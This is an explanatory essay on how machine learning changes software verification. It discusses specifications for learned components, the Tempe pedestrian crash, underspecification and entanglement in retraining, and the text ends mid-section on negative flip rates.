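# Deductive and inductive software development: how machine learning changes verification and assurance

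## Written rules, learned behaviour and what verification means

Software verification means checking that a program meets a statement of what it should do. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the instructions they later checked. This is deductive development, in which engineers derive explicit rules from a statement of what the system should do. Machine learning is inductive development, in which engineers supply examples and a learning algorithm infers the behaviour. There may then be neither a full statement to check the program against nor a readable rule to inspect.

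An engineer who knows a machine can write a rule for detecting faults, such as reporting a fault if the temperature sensor reads above 90°C. Alternatively, the engineer can collect past readings, label each one normal or faulty, and let a learning algorithm find a condition that separates them. This example comes from *AIリスク対策技術* (2026), a Japanese survey of techniques for reducing AI risk from the Japan Science and Technology Agency's Center for Research and Development Strategy (JST CRDS). The survey describes the written system as following a condition that a person chose, and the learned one as acquiring its condition statistically and acting probabilistically. The word "probabilistically" can mislead, because many trained models always give the same answer to the same reading, and the uncertainty is about whether that answer is right.

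### The vocabulary, on the written version

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough to judge whether a system meets it. The specification for the written detector could be to report "fault" for every reading above 90.0°C and "normal" for every other reading the sensor can produce. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that both the system and its specification serve the real need. The detector could pass every verification and still be worthless if the bearings on this machine seize at 70°C or if the sensor is too far from the part that overheats.

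A tester needs a test oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. Here the oracle only has to compare the reading with 90. Coverage measures how much of a program, model or input space a set of tests has exercised. The rule contains one decision with two outcomes, so two tests, at 85°C and 95°C, exercise all of the code. They would still miss the common mistake of writing "at or above" instead of "above", which changes the output only at exactly 90.0°C. If the sensor reports tenths of a degree between −40°C and 150°C, there are 1,901 possible readings, and a tester can run them all.

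Assurance is broader than any of this. It is justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use, together with the evidence and reasoning behind that confidence. For the detector, it would include the test results, the sensor's calibration record, the reasons for choosing 90°C, and an argument connecting these to the claim that the machine will stop before it is damaged.

### The V-model and its premise

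Most systems hold thousands of such rules, and the V-model gives engineers an order in which to write and check them. Developers work down the left arm of the V, from requirements through basic and detailed design to code. Testers then work up the right arm, from unit tests through integration tests to system tests. Sato explains in *A Study of Quality Management in the Transition of Information Systems* that the test stages follow the design stages in reverse order, and each test stage confirms the output of one design stage.

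The requirement is that the detector stops the machine before a fault damages it. The basic design has three parts, which read the sensor, judge the reading and cut the power. The detailed design fixes the threshold, the units and the response to a dead sensor, and a programmer turns it into code. A unit test then gives the judging part readings of 89.9, 90.0 and 90.1. An integration test connects that part to the sensor reader and would reveal if the reader delivers the wrong units, such as Fahrenheit. In the system test, somebody heats the machine and checks whether it stops.

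All this assumes, as JST CRDS states, that developers can break the system's functions down level by level, from the abstract to the concrete, and that the quality of the whole builds up from the quality of the parts. If the judging part is correct for every reading, the integration test does not need to check it again and can concentrate on the connections between parts.

### Training, held-out data and generalisation

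The learned detector starts as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters (in a neural network, mostly weights). Write f(x; θ) for its output on a reading x when the parameters have the values θ. Given n examples, each a reading xᵢ with its label yᵢ, training searches for values of θ that make the average loss small:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label.

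A small average loss on the training examples is, by itself, weak evidence that a model will detect new faults. A program that stored every training reading with its label and answered "normal" to all others would score perfectly on those readings but miss every new fault. The factory needs generalisation, which means good performance on data not used in training. Developers estimate it by testing the model on data held back from training. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 labelled readings are used for training and the other 2,000 form a held-out test set. If the model misjudges 20 of the 2,000, its estimated error rate is 1%.

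A model that always answers "normal" would also have an error rate of 1% if exactly 20 of the held-out readings were faults. The estimate is also reliable only if the held-out readings play no part in any decision about the model, including the choice among rival versions. Developers usually set aside a further portion of the data for that choice. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in which the data were collected. A new lubricant or a hot summer may produce readings unlike any in the test set. This difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

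JST CRDS's *AIソフトウェア工学* (2023), an earlier survey in the same series, separates a training phase from an inference phase, in which the finished model judges new inputs. Existing quality methods assume a test between the two phases. Some models keep learning while in use, which leaves no point between the phases for that test, and the survey describes their quality as much harder to assure.

### Where the learned version leaves the V-model

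When a trained model judges the sensor reading, the machine must still stop before it suffers damage. The basic design also stays the same, since something must still read the sensor, judge the reading and cut the power. The refinement from requirement to detailed design stops at the judging step, where no detailed design gives the correct output for each reading. If anyone could have written one, there would have been little reason to train a model.

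In held-out data, each label gives the correct output for one reading, so the labels act as a test oracle. JST CRDS therefore slightly overstated the problem in 2023 when it concluded that tests have no settled pass or fail where nobody has defined correct behaviour. But the oracle works only for labelled readings, and the labels don't determine whether 20 errors in 2,000 is good enough.

Choosing the tests becomes harder too. The 2023 survey gives the example of a simple device in which button A turns on a light and button B makes a sound. A tester can list every case and its right answer before starting. According to the survey, large conventional systems have too many cases for such a list, but learned components also lack the written logic from which to start one. A team testing a self-driving car's perception can think of rain, fog and someone stepping out from behind an obstacle, but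 it has no document to use in judging when the list is long enough.

Building the system back up from its parts also fails because of entanglement, which means that adding one example to the training data can change the behaviour of the whole model. JST CRDS concludes that neither breaking a system down into parts nor building it up from them works for machine learning.

The problem is confined to the learned component, the part of the system whose behaviour came from training. The code that reads the sensor and the circuit that cuts the power can go through the V-model as before. Not every learned component needs heavy assurance, either. According to the 2026 survey, the need depends on how serious a mistake would be, how directly the model's output turns into action, and how hard it is to control the surroundings. Machines that read addresses and sorted post were in service before 2000,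 but their mistakes were fairly harmless and their surroundings fairly easy to control. Driving and medical diagnosis put lives at stake in conditions that nobody can fully list. In a 2023 footnote, JST CRDS also warned against assuming that learned systems are inherently less safe, explaining that the methods for engineering them had not caught up.

### Where the framing came from

The terms "deductive" and "inductive" were already in use in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a review of that field, traces the deductive branch to Cordell Green, who treated synthesis as theorem proving in 1969, and to Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger. In deductive synthesis, the specification is a logical formula, ∀x ∃z R(x, z), meaning that for every input x there is an output z that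 has the required relation R to x. The synthesiser looks for a constructive proof, which shows how to find z, and extracts a program from the proof.

Their worked example is a function that decides whether a number n is less than or equal to every element of a list. The proof goes by induction on the list. If the list is empty, the condition holds trivially, so the program returns "true". If the list has a first element h and a remainder t, the condition holds exactly when n ≤ h and the condition also holds for t. So the program compares n with h, returns "false" if n is larger, and otherwise calls itself on t. The proof establishes, without testing, that the program is correct for every number and every finite list. This method requires a complete formal specification, which, as Arnania and colleagues note, is often as hard to write as the code.

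Inductive synthesis starts from an incomplete specification, typically a few examples of inputs and outputs, and searches for a program that fits them. A person can usually still read the resulting program. Neural networks also learn from examples, but training produces a large set of numbers rather than readable code.

Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, gave this change its best-known name in *Software 2.0* (2017). He called hand-written instructions Software 1.0 and the weights of neural networks Software 2.0. In his analogy, a network's source code is its dataset plus its architecture, which provides a rough skeleton of the program. Training fills in the details, "compiling" the source code into a working program. When a network fails on rare cases, developers add labelled examples of those cases instead of editing code. Karpathy was enthusiastic, but he acknowledged that in many applications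 developers would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

A year later the same idea reached research policy. JST CRDS's *Toward New-generation Software Engineering to Guarantee Safety and Reliability* (2018) observed that machine learning "inductively defines a system's operation" from data, so established software engineering methods do not always apply. It proposed a new field, "AI software engineering", which it roughly equated with Software 2.0. Its priorities for basic research were the quality of machine learning itself, the safety of whole systems, the opacity of models and a framework for solving problems efficiently. The proposal sought public research funding, which was an incentive to emphasise the break with the past.

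By 2026 JST CRDS had divided the history of system building into four paradigms and labelled the last three Software 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Karpathy had adopted the existing label Software 3.0 in a talk in June 2025. In his notes to the talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy (2025) described large language models as a new kind of computer that people program in English.

| Paradigm | What people supply | Label |
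|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Logic circuits | none |
| Programming | Written instructions | Software 1.0 |
| Machine learning | Examples | Software 2.0 |
| Generative AI | Requests in ordinary language | Software 3.0 |

The last row corresponds to dialogue-driven development, in which a person tells a generative model (a trained model that produces text, code or other content in response to a prompt) what is wanted and corrects the result over several exchanges. Its casual form is called vibe coding. The paradigms in the table coexist. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reports that Karpathy's diagram shows all three kinds of software side by side, with the newest spreading and partly replacing the others. The last paradigm is also something of a mixture, since the generative model is a product of inductive development, while the code it writes may be as readable as any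 programmer's.

Writers use "inductive" and "deductive" differently. Sato calls a whole development process inductive when a team builds, measures and adjusts towards an unclear goal, and deductive when the work proceeds in orderly stages. The meaning of "verify" varies even more. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, writes that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 what they can verify. He means tasks in which an automatic process can reward each attempt, so that a model can practise many times. In the vocabulary above, that process is a test oracle that is easy to run. A model trained against it has a good record on past attempts, which is much weaker evidence than a check that it meets a specification.

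### How sharp is the contrast?

The idealised account of deductive development drew heavy criticism long before machine learning was common. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued against the idea that proofs could establish the correctness of real software, and much of their argument applies directly to the V-model. They pointed out that specifications of real systems are long, peculiar and unstable. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of a compiler or operating system fills volumes that nobody believes to be complete. Requirements begin as informal wishes, so the step from wish to formal text can never be formal. They also saw no reason to think that many small verifications add up to a large one, because changing one line can break a program in ways nobody predicted.

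Engineers have also accepted a hand-written algorithm on its track record, much as they accept an opaque trained network. They used Reverse Cuthill-McKee for years because it did far better than its predecessor in laboratory tests and in production. The theoretical demonstration came only later.

Some of their argument no longer holds up. De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never pass a real-life program, but CompCert, a C compiler described by Arnania and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program keeps the meaning of its source. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, later judged that it had made excellent observations and drawn wrong conclusions from them. That seems right, since the observations about specifications stand whether or not proofs are feasible. They imply that a complete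 specification like the one in the detector example is available only for small problems.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification*. He argued that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures, so no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious reply, denied that verification had ever aimed at an absolute guarantee. Peter Ladkin (2019), a specialist in system safety, points out in *Fetzer* that to verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and if the specification demands nothing, the proof takes one step. This trivial case is enough to refute the claim that programs cannot be verified. It is also a reminder that a verdict of "verified" is worth no more than the specification behind it. Paulson (2025),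 in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, grants that proofs rest on assumptions, such as that the hardware and the compiler work, and asks engineers to deal with each of them, by proof or otherwise.

Fetzer's objection gives little reason to favour either the 90°C rule or the trained model, because a failing processor can disrupt one as easily as the other.

The limits of testing do more to narrow the gap. Sato notes that the number of test cases needed to exercise every path through a system grows exponentially, so nobody can run them all. If the written detector had ten sensors instead of one, each with 1,901 possible readings, there would be more than 10³² combinations. Software therefore goes into service with mistakes in it. In a Japanese survey that Sato cites, the median system showed one defect per 100,000 lines of code after release, and the average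 was ten times as high.

Inductive development also involves a good deal of written code. People write the training program, choose the architecture and maintain the tools around both. Some properties are easier to check in the network than in hand-written code. A typical network consists mostly of matrix multiplications and a simple threshold operation. Karpathy points out that it therefore does the same amount of computation on every input, uses a constant amount of memory and is almost certain never to enter an endless loop. Large hand-written programs rarely have these properties.

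JST CRDS counts decision trees, which sort cases by a series of simple comparisons, among the learned models that people can interpret. A small tree trained on the temperature readings might produce the rule "above 88.7°C means fault", which an engineer could read, question and adopt. The engineer's own 90°C threshold probably came from past breakdowns. Both versions involved induction, but for the written rule a person did it and put the conclusion into words before anyone built the detector.

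Even allowing for the objections, deductive development differs from inductive development mainly in that someone writes the general rule down. Karpathy's comparison of training with compiling shows why this matters. A C program already specifies what should happen on every input that the language rules cover, and a correct compiler such as CompCert preserves that behaviour. A dataset of 8,000 readings specifies the answer only for those readings. Bug-free training code will return some function that fits them well, but training again from a different random starting point may return another function, which disagrees with the first on readings outside the dataset. So a proof that the training code is correct would be useful, but it would not show that the model is correct.

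The same absence affects how much a tester can conclude from one test. The written rule plainly handles 91°C and 140°C in the same way, so one test at 95°C stands for every temperature above the threshold. De Millo and colleagues were right that this kind of reasoning is laborious and often goes wrong in a large program, but it is still possible, and when a test fails, a programmer can trace the failure to particular lines and compare them with what was intended. Reading a neural network's weights gives a tester no comparable reason to treat 95°C and 140°C alike. A badly documented program of a million lines may be closer to the network in this respect than to the one-line rule, but more documentation and more patient reading would help a tester much more with the program than with the network. To trust the network at an untested temperature, the tester needs a reason that doesn't depend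 on the text of a rule.

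## Specifying what a learned component must do

Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a person in a camera image, whereas an engineer could have written the rule for the temperature sensor. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) observe that developers turn to learning for vision because they cannot specify the task clearly, yet still need requirements to verify the result.

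*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes requiring car makers to check, before training anything, whether ordinary code could meet the safety requirement, and to write that code if it could. For example, a team would write code to "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can establish that something is there. The team would need machine learning to "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian.

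They also estimated how much the lack of a specification limits the methods available for checking software. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, recommends dozens of these methods, some more strongly than others. Weighted by strength of recommendation, only about half of the verification and testing methods still apply without a specification, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. So a specification would help a good deal even for a neural network that nobody can read.

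### Trying to define a pedestrian

*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) uses the pedestrian as an example of a hard-to-specify concept, one that people recognise easily but struggle to define. Requirements may still depend on such concepts. *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept* (Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues, 2021) quotes a requirement that a system locate the pedestrian to within 0.5 metres, which sets a precise distance but relies on the imprecise term "pedestrian".

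An everyday definition of a pedestrian, "a person travelling on foot", excludes someone in a wheelchair and leaves it unclear whether someone standing on a bicycle counts. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests writing "person" instead, to match the intent. But "person" also includes bus passengers, and a car that braked for every one of them would be useless.

Salay and Czarnecki try to define a pedestrian by describing the body. A sufficient condition guarantees that an image shows a pedestrian, and a necessary condition holds for every image that does. Their sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. It misses a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is out of sight. It also accepts a shop-window mannequin, so it is sufficient only with high probability. Their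 necessary condition, being less than 8 feet tall, holds for nearly every pedestrian but also for dustbins. A full definition would need a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The body-parts condition also has what they call a grounding problem, because it defines "pedestrian" using "leg" and "head", which are just as hard to define in terms of pixels.

Occlusion, distance and light make the requirement even harder to write, because they limit what the camera records. A requirement that covers only people with at least half of the body in view leaves out a child starting to step out from behind a parked car, who may need detecting most urgently. If the requirement covers people with any part of the body in view, the component must recognise a person from a shoe alone.

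To set a detection distance, a team might require the component to detect anyone at least 50 pixels tall in the image. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult reaches that height at 34 metres, but a 1.1-metre child does so only at 22 metres. This seemingly neutral rule therefore gives the driver 12 metres less warning of the child. For night driving, the obvious wording, "every pedestrian who is visible", leaves open to whom the pedestrian must be visible.

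### The missing case in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

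The driving system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and the class affected its prediction of the object's path. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It treated an object classified as "other" as stationary. It assigned no particular goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

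Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds the classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then became "bicycle". After each change, the system had no history to show that she was moving across the road. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

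Uber's automated driving system could brake at up to 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds at that speed. The sensors had detected the pedestrian in time. According to the NTSB, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The design still omitted this case after Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

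The omission was one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road while she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. The crash was not only a failure of machine learning, because discarding the history and delaying the brakes were design decisions of the kind that people write down. An omission in the requirements can therefore do as much damage in written rules as in a trained model.

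Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the revised system would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this estimate itself, for a crash it already knew about.

If no one can specify a requirement, Salay and Czarnecki recommend strengthening it until someone can. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that avoids all obstacles need not know which are pedestrians. In Tempe, this would have meant braking for anything moving into the lane, whatever its class. The car would also have braked more often for harmless objects, which Uber's engineers were trying to prevent. The class still matters if a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

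### Examples in place of a definition

People can label examples even when nobody can write the definition. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* counts the dataset as part of the specification and says it should meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency as a written one. Salay and Czarnecki had argued in 2018 that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a written specification, because it defines the correct output only for its own examples, which may not represent other inputs. They disagree less in practice than this suggests, because both call for explicit requirements on the data.

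Correct labels can still specify the wrong task. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes how, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers trained detectors on chest scans from infected patients and used a common set of children's scans as the healthy comparison. The resulting models distinguished adults from children. Even if every label was accurate, "has Covid" and "is an adult" fitted the labels about equally well, so the data didn't indicate which one the developers meant.

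Barzamini and colleagues looked for concepts missing from pedestrian datasets. They mined books, dictionaries and encyclopedias for terms connected with "pedestrian" and built a network of related concepts. "Wheelchair" was prominent in the network but absent from four of the five datasets they examined. They added 608 images of people in wheelchairs to the training data of a standard object detector and tested the detector on 106 new ones. Recall, the share of people found, rose from 87% to 94%, and precision, the share of detections that were correct, rose from 15% to 76%.

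So the detector had already found most of the people, and part of the jump in precision may come from a labelling convention. The test labels put one box around the person and the wheelchair together, which the detector had not originally been trained to do. Ambiguity about where to draw a box is common enough to matter. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) links vague specifications for data and labels to difficulty in verifying safety-critical software. Text mining is also limited to the cases that people have written about.

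Requirements on the data make some gaps easier to find. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians, and groups its data requirements as relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. One requirement is that every image with pedestrians must contain exactly one. A reviewer can check this by counting, and can see that the data provide no evidence about two people walking side by side. But a dataset can pass every such check without determining which features a model will learn from it.

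The SMIRK requirements refer throughout to an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. Narrowing the domain, say to daylight on a straight rural road, leaves fewer cases to consider, but it does not define a pedestrian or stop people from walking into the road. Software restricted Uber's cars to an area that the company had mapped beforehand, and Herzberg was in that area when one of them hit her.

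Another common substitute is a threshold, such as "detect at least 99% of pedestrians". If 100 of 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, a model that misses all 100 and finds everyone else meets the requirement. A separate threshold for each group would catch this, but only for groups that somebody thought to list.

### Human sight as the reference

Hu and colleagues define visibility by measuring what people can see. They start from the principle that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's either.

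To apply it they need a scale for the size of a change. Comparing pixel values would be misleading, because making a dark picture brighter can help a viewer while making a bright one brighter can hide the object. They use an established score of image quality, visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 when an altered image x′ is as good as the original x. The visual change is

Δ(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′),

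or zero if people cannot notice the change or if it improves the image. Two kinds of requirement follow, each with a limit t that comes from experiments:

- **Correctness-preservation:** over all changes with Δ ≤ t, the model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- **Prediction-preservation:** over all changes with Δ ≤ t, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for barely altered images. This needs no correct labels.

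About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then decided whether it contained a car. The researchers applied eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, to 1,000 images each and had five people judge every version. The limit t is the point at which human performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For frost, t was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for prediction.

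They then checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result is less damning than it sounds, because the test could be impossible to pass. With added noise, a widely used network called ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. Given that spread, it could have passed only by scoring about one point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because it already scored 99.5% on the originals. The size of the losses is more informative than the failures. Models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lost about half a point or less. Among models for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small, blurry images, the loss from changes in contrast ranged from 0.8 to 8 points.

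A model can also pass while performing badly, because it is compared with its own accuracy on unaltered images. In the paper's example, a network that gets one image in three right, before and after a change in brightness, satisfies correctness-preservation. A pedestrian detector that misses wheelchair users in clear weather could go on missing them in frost. The limits also apply only to one task and one kind of image. On CIFAR-10 the limit for frost fell to 0.61, so a team that wanted such a requirement for pedestrians would need new experiments. Human sight can also be too low a standard for a car with other sensors. In Tempe, radar detected Herzberg more than three seconds before she became visible on the camera recordings, which was about two seconds before the impact. The NTSB thought, however, that a person at the scene could have seen much more than the recordings show.

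### Properties that cover part of the task

Hu and colleagues' requirements are partial specifications, which rule out some behaviour without determining every answer. Salay and Czarnecki define the simplest type, an invariance, as a change g to the input that leaves the output the same:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I.

Moving the picture one pixel to the right, for example, should not turn a pedestrian into something else. If the output includes a location, that location should move with the picture, a property called equivariance. One such rule covers every possible image, which no dataset can do. Developers can use it to choose a type of model, guide training or check outputs on the road. Testers call these rules metamorphic relations. The robustness properties that researchers try to prove about neural networks are metamorphic relations restricted to small changes to the input.

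Taken literally, though, the one-pixel rule is false. Repeated one-pixel shifts eventually move the pedestrian out of the picture, but the rule still requires the detector to answer "yes". An invariance therefore has to be limited to a range of changes, and Hu and colleagues' experiments are one way to find that range. A detector that always answers "no" also satisfies every invariance, so these properties are useful only alongside some measure of accuracy.

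Partial specifications are easier to write when each input has a fixed meaning. Scott (2023), in *Requirements Engineering Retrospectives on Machine Learning Learners and Verification*, observes that engineers can often write them for tabular data, unlike for perception. For example, engineers could require that if the learned temperature model reports a fault at one temperature, it also reports a fault at every higher one. Anyone can understand and debate that requirement. A pixel has no such fixed meaning, because the same brightness value may belong to a face or a wall.

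### Equal scores, different models

Training settles whatever the requirements leave open. A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns may then depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training.

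Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only that difference. With time in days, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, under 5%. A fitting procedure returns one pair or the other depending on where its search starts.

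D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with real genetic data. They built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, varying only which of several closely correlated genetic variants each model used. The models performed about equally on held-out British participants but differed far more on participants classed as non-British. A model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135).

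For neural networks, the researchers repeated the training with small variations, mainly in the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, with a spread of only 0.11 points, and thirty copies of a larger model reached 86.2%, with a spread of 0.09. They then ran stress tests, which probe a model with chosen inputs, such as noisy images or particular groups of patients. Copies with nearly identical held-out scores behaved differently on these tests in every field the researchers examined: computer vision, medical imaging, language and clinical prediction.

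The differences between copies are important because misleading patterns in the training data, the usual explanation for such faults, can't account for them. Some skin cancer models, for example, learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink improves predictions on data like that, so every well-trained copy should have the same fault. Where copies differ, a better model was available, but the pipeline had no way to select it. The experiments probably understate the problem, since varying the seed explores only a few of the models that would score equally well.

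Hu and colleagues later found a related pattern among models from different pipelines. One of seven networks ranked second for accuracy on heavily compressed images but last for keeping its answers stable. This evidence is weaker because the networks differed in more than their seeds, but it also counts against treating a single score as a specification.

A team can train several copies of a component and keep the one that does best in stress tests. The team must decide which conditions to test, and each decision adds a requirement. Epidemiologists add a similar constraint when they use patient studies to estimate D, the average time a person stays infectious, separately. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that such constraints need not reduce held-out accuracy.

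### Is a model more like a program or a requirement?

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that a trained model resembles a requirement more than a program. Requirements engineers gather information about a task and write down how the system should behave. Training likewise turns data about a task into a numerical description of how inputs should lead to outputs. The code that runs the model usually follows this description faithfully. When a detector misses a wheelchair user, the description is wrong, but the code has no bug. The model therefore needs to be checked against the real need, which is validation rather than verification.

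Lecture slides by El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020), in *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, also teach that the model "is just a Specification", so if a correct implementation gives a wrong result, the model may be the wrong one. Barzamini and colleagues likewise describe models as suggesting specifications instead of implementing known ones. The argument fits the Covid example well, because checking against the labels would never have exposed the fault, but a doctor who asked what the model was responding to might have found it.

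The analogy is weaker for review. People validate a written requirement by reading it, noticing what it omits and arguing about it. They can't do that with millions of weights, so they have to validate the model by trying it out, which is much closer to testing a program.

Others object that enough of the task can be specified to make verification worthwhile. *Machine Learning with Requirements* argues that specifying and verifying requirements would reduce the risk of dangerous unintended behaviour. Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applies the requirement to the whole vehicle instead of the perception network. An emergency braking system, for example, must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. Verification then checks whether the system, combined with a model of its environment, always does so. Engineers can state the distance in metres without defining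 a pedestrian in pixels, but they must still decide which people appear in the simulated environment and how they move. A simulation in which everyone uses the crosswalk would also have missed the Tempe case.

Recent work in requirements engineering tries to connect the two levels. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025) examines how to derive traceable requirements for the learned component of a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, survey existing approaches and warn that traditional ones may not suit components that depend on data. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes a framework that starts from the needs of users, engineers and others affected. It argues that the field still lacks a systematic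 process for reasoning about both those needs and the constraints of development.

Kästner's argument holds for the meaning of "pedestrian", which no partial specification captures and which people can only validate, but not for the component as a whole. A detector that changes its output when the image shifts by one pixel has failed a stated requirement, however "pedestrian" is defined. In Tempe, a requirement to keep track of any moving object, whatever its class, would have been easy to write and check, and would probably have done more to protect Herzberg than a better definition of "pedestrian".

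## Why changes to a learned model do not stay local

Uber corrected its object tracking after the Tempe crash by editing code. When a learned detector misses wheelchair users, its developers instead add images of wheelchair users to the training data and retrain it, since there is no comparable line of code to edit. Because of entanglement, retraining can change any of the detector's outputs, including those for people it already detected.

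### One added point

Fitting a straight line to a few points is enough to produce entanglement. The method of least squares chooses a and b in y = a + bx so that the sum of the squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)², is as small as possible. For the points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), the best line is y = x, which passes through all three. Now add a fourth point, (3,0). The mean of x becomes 1.5 and the mean of y becomes 0.75, so

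b = Σ(xᵢ − 1.5)(yᵢ − 0.75) / Σ(xᵢ − 1.5)² = 0.5 / 5 = 0.1

a = 0.75 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6

and the new line is y = 0.6 + 0.1x.

| x | Correct y | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |

The three answers that were exactly right are now wrong, and the answer for the new point, though closer, is still wrong too.

A programmer would instead have added a rule that returns 0 if x is above 2.5 and returns x otherwise. Anyone reading the rule can see that answers for x up to 2.5 stay the same. The effects of a change are harder to foresee in a large program, but a programmer can at least look for them by tracing which code depends on the new line.

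The straight line is an extreme case, because two numbers determine every prediction. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the answer of the closest example, would have changed its predictions only above x = 2.5. Neural networks have far more parameters than the line, but a typical network uses most of them for every answer, so its developers can't tell in advance how far a change will spread.

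### From one model to the whole system

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, Google, 2015) summed up entanglement as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model has inputs x₁ to xₙ and the usual values of x₁ shift, retraining may change the weight on every other input. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings or how developers select the data.

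In a system with a learned component, engineers can no longer change one part, check it against its own specification and leave the others alone, so the V-model's step from verified parts to a verified whole fails. Other parts can come to depend on the learned component's actual behaviour, including its errors. Sculley and colleagues warn that correcting a miscalibrated signal can harm another model that uses it as input. Suppose a learned sensor model reads 2°C too high, and a fault detector trained on its output has learned to report faults at readings above 92°C, which correspond to true temperatures above 90°C. Correcting the sensor model makes it more accurate on its own tests, but the detector no longer reports a fault when a machine is at 91°C.

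Similarly, when models vote, improving one of them can make the combined result worse. Suppose model A is wrong about images 1, 2 and 3, model B about 4 and 5, and model C about 6 and 7. The majority is right every time. If retraining leaves A wrong only about images 4 and 5, A makes one fewer error, but it now shares its errors with B, so the majority is wrong about both images.

### Negative flips

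A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, proposed measuring such cases with the negative flip rate:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

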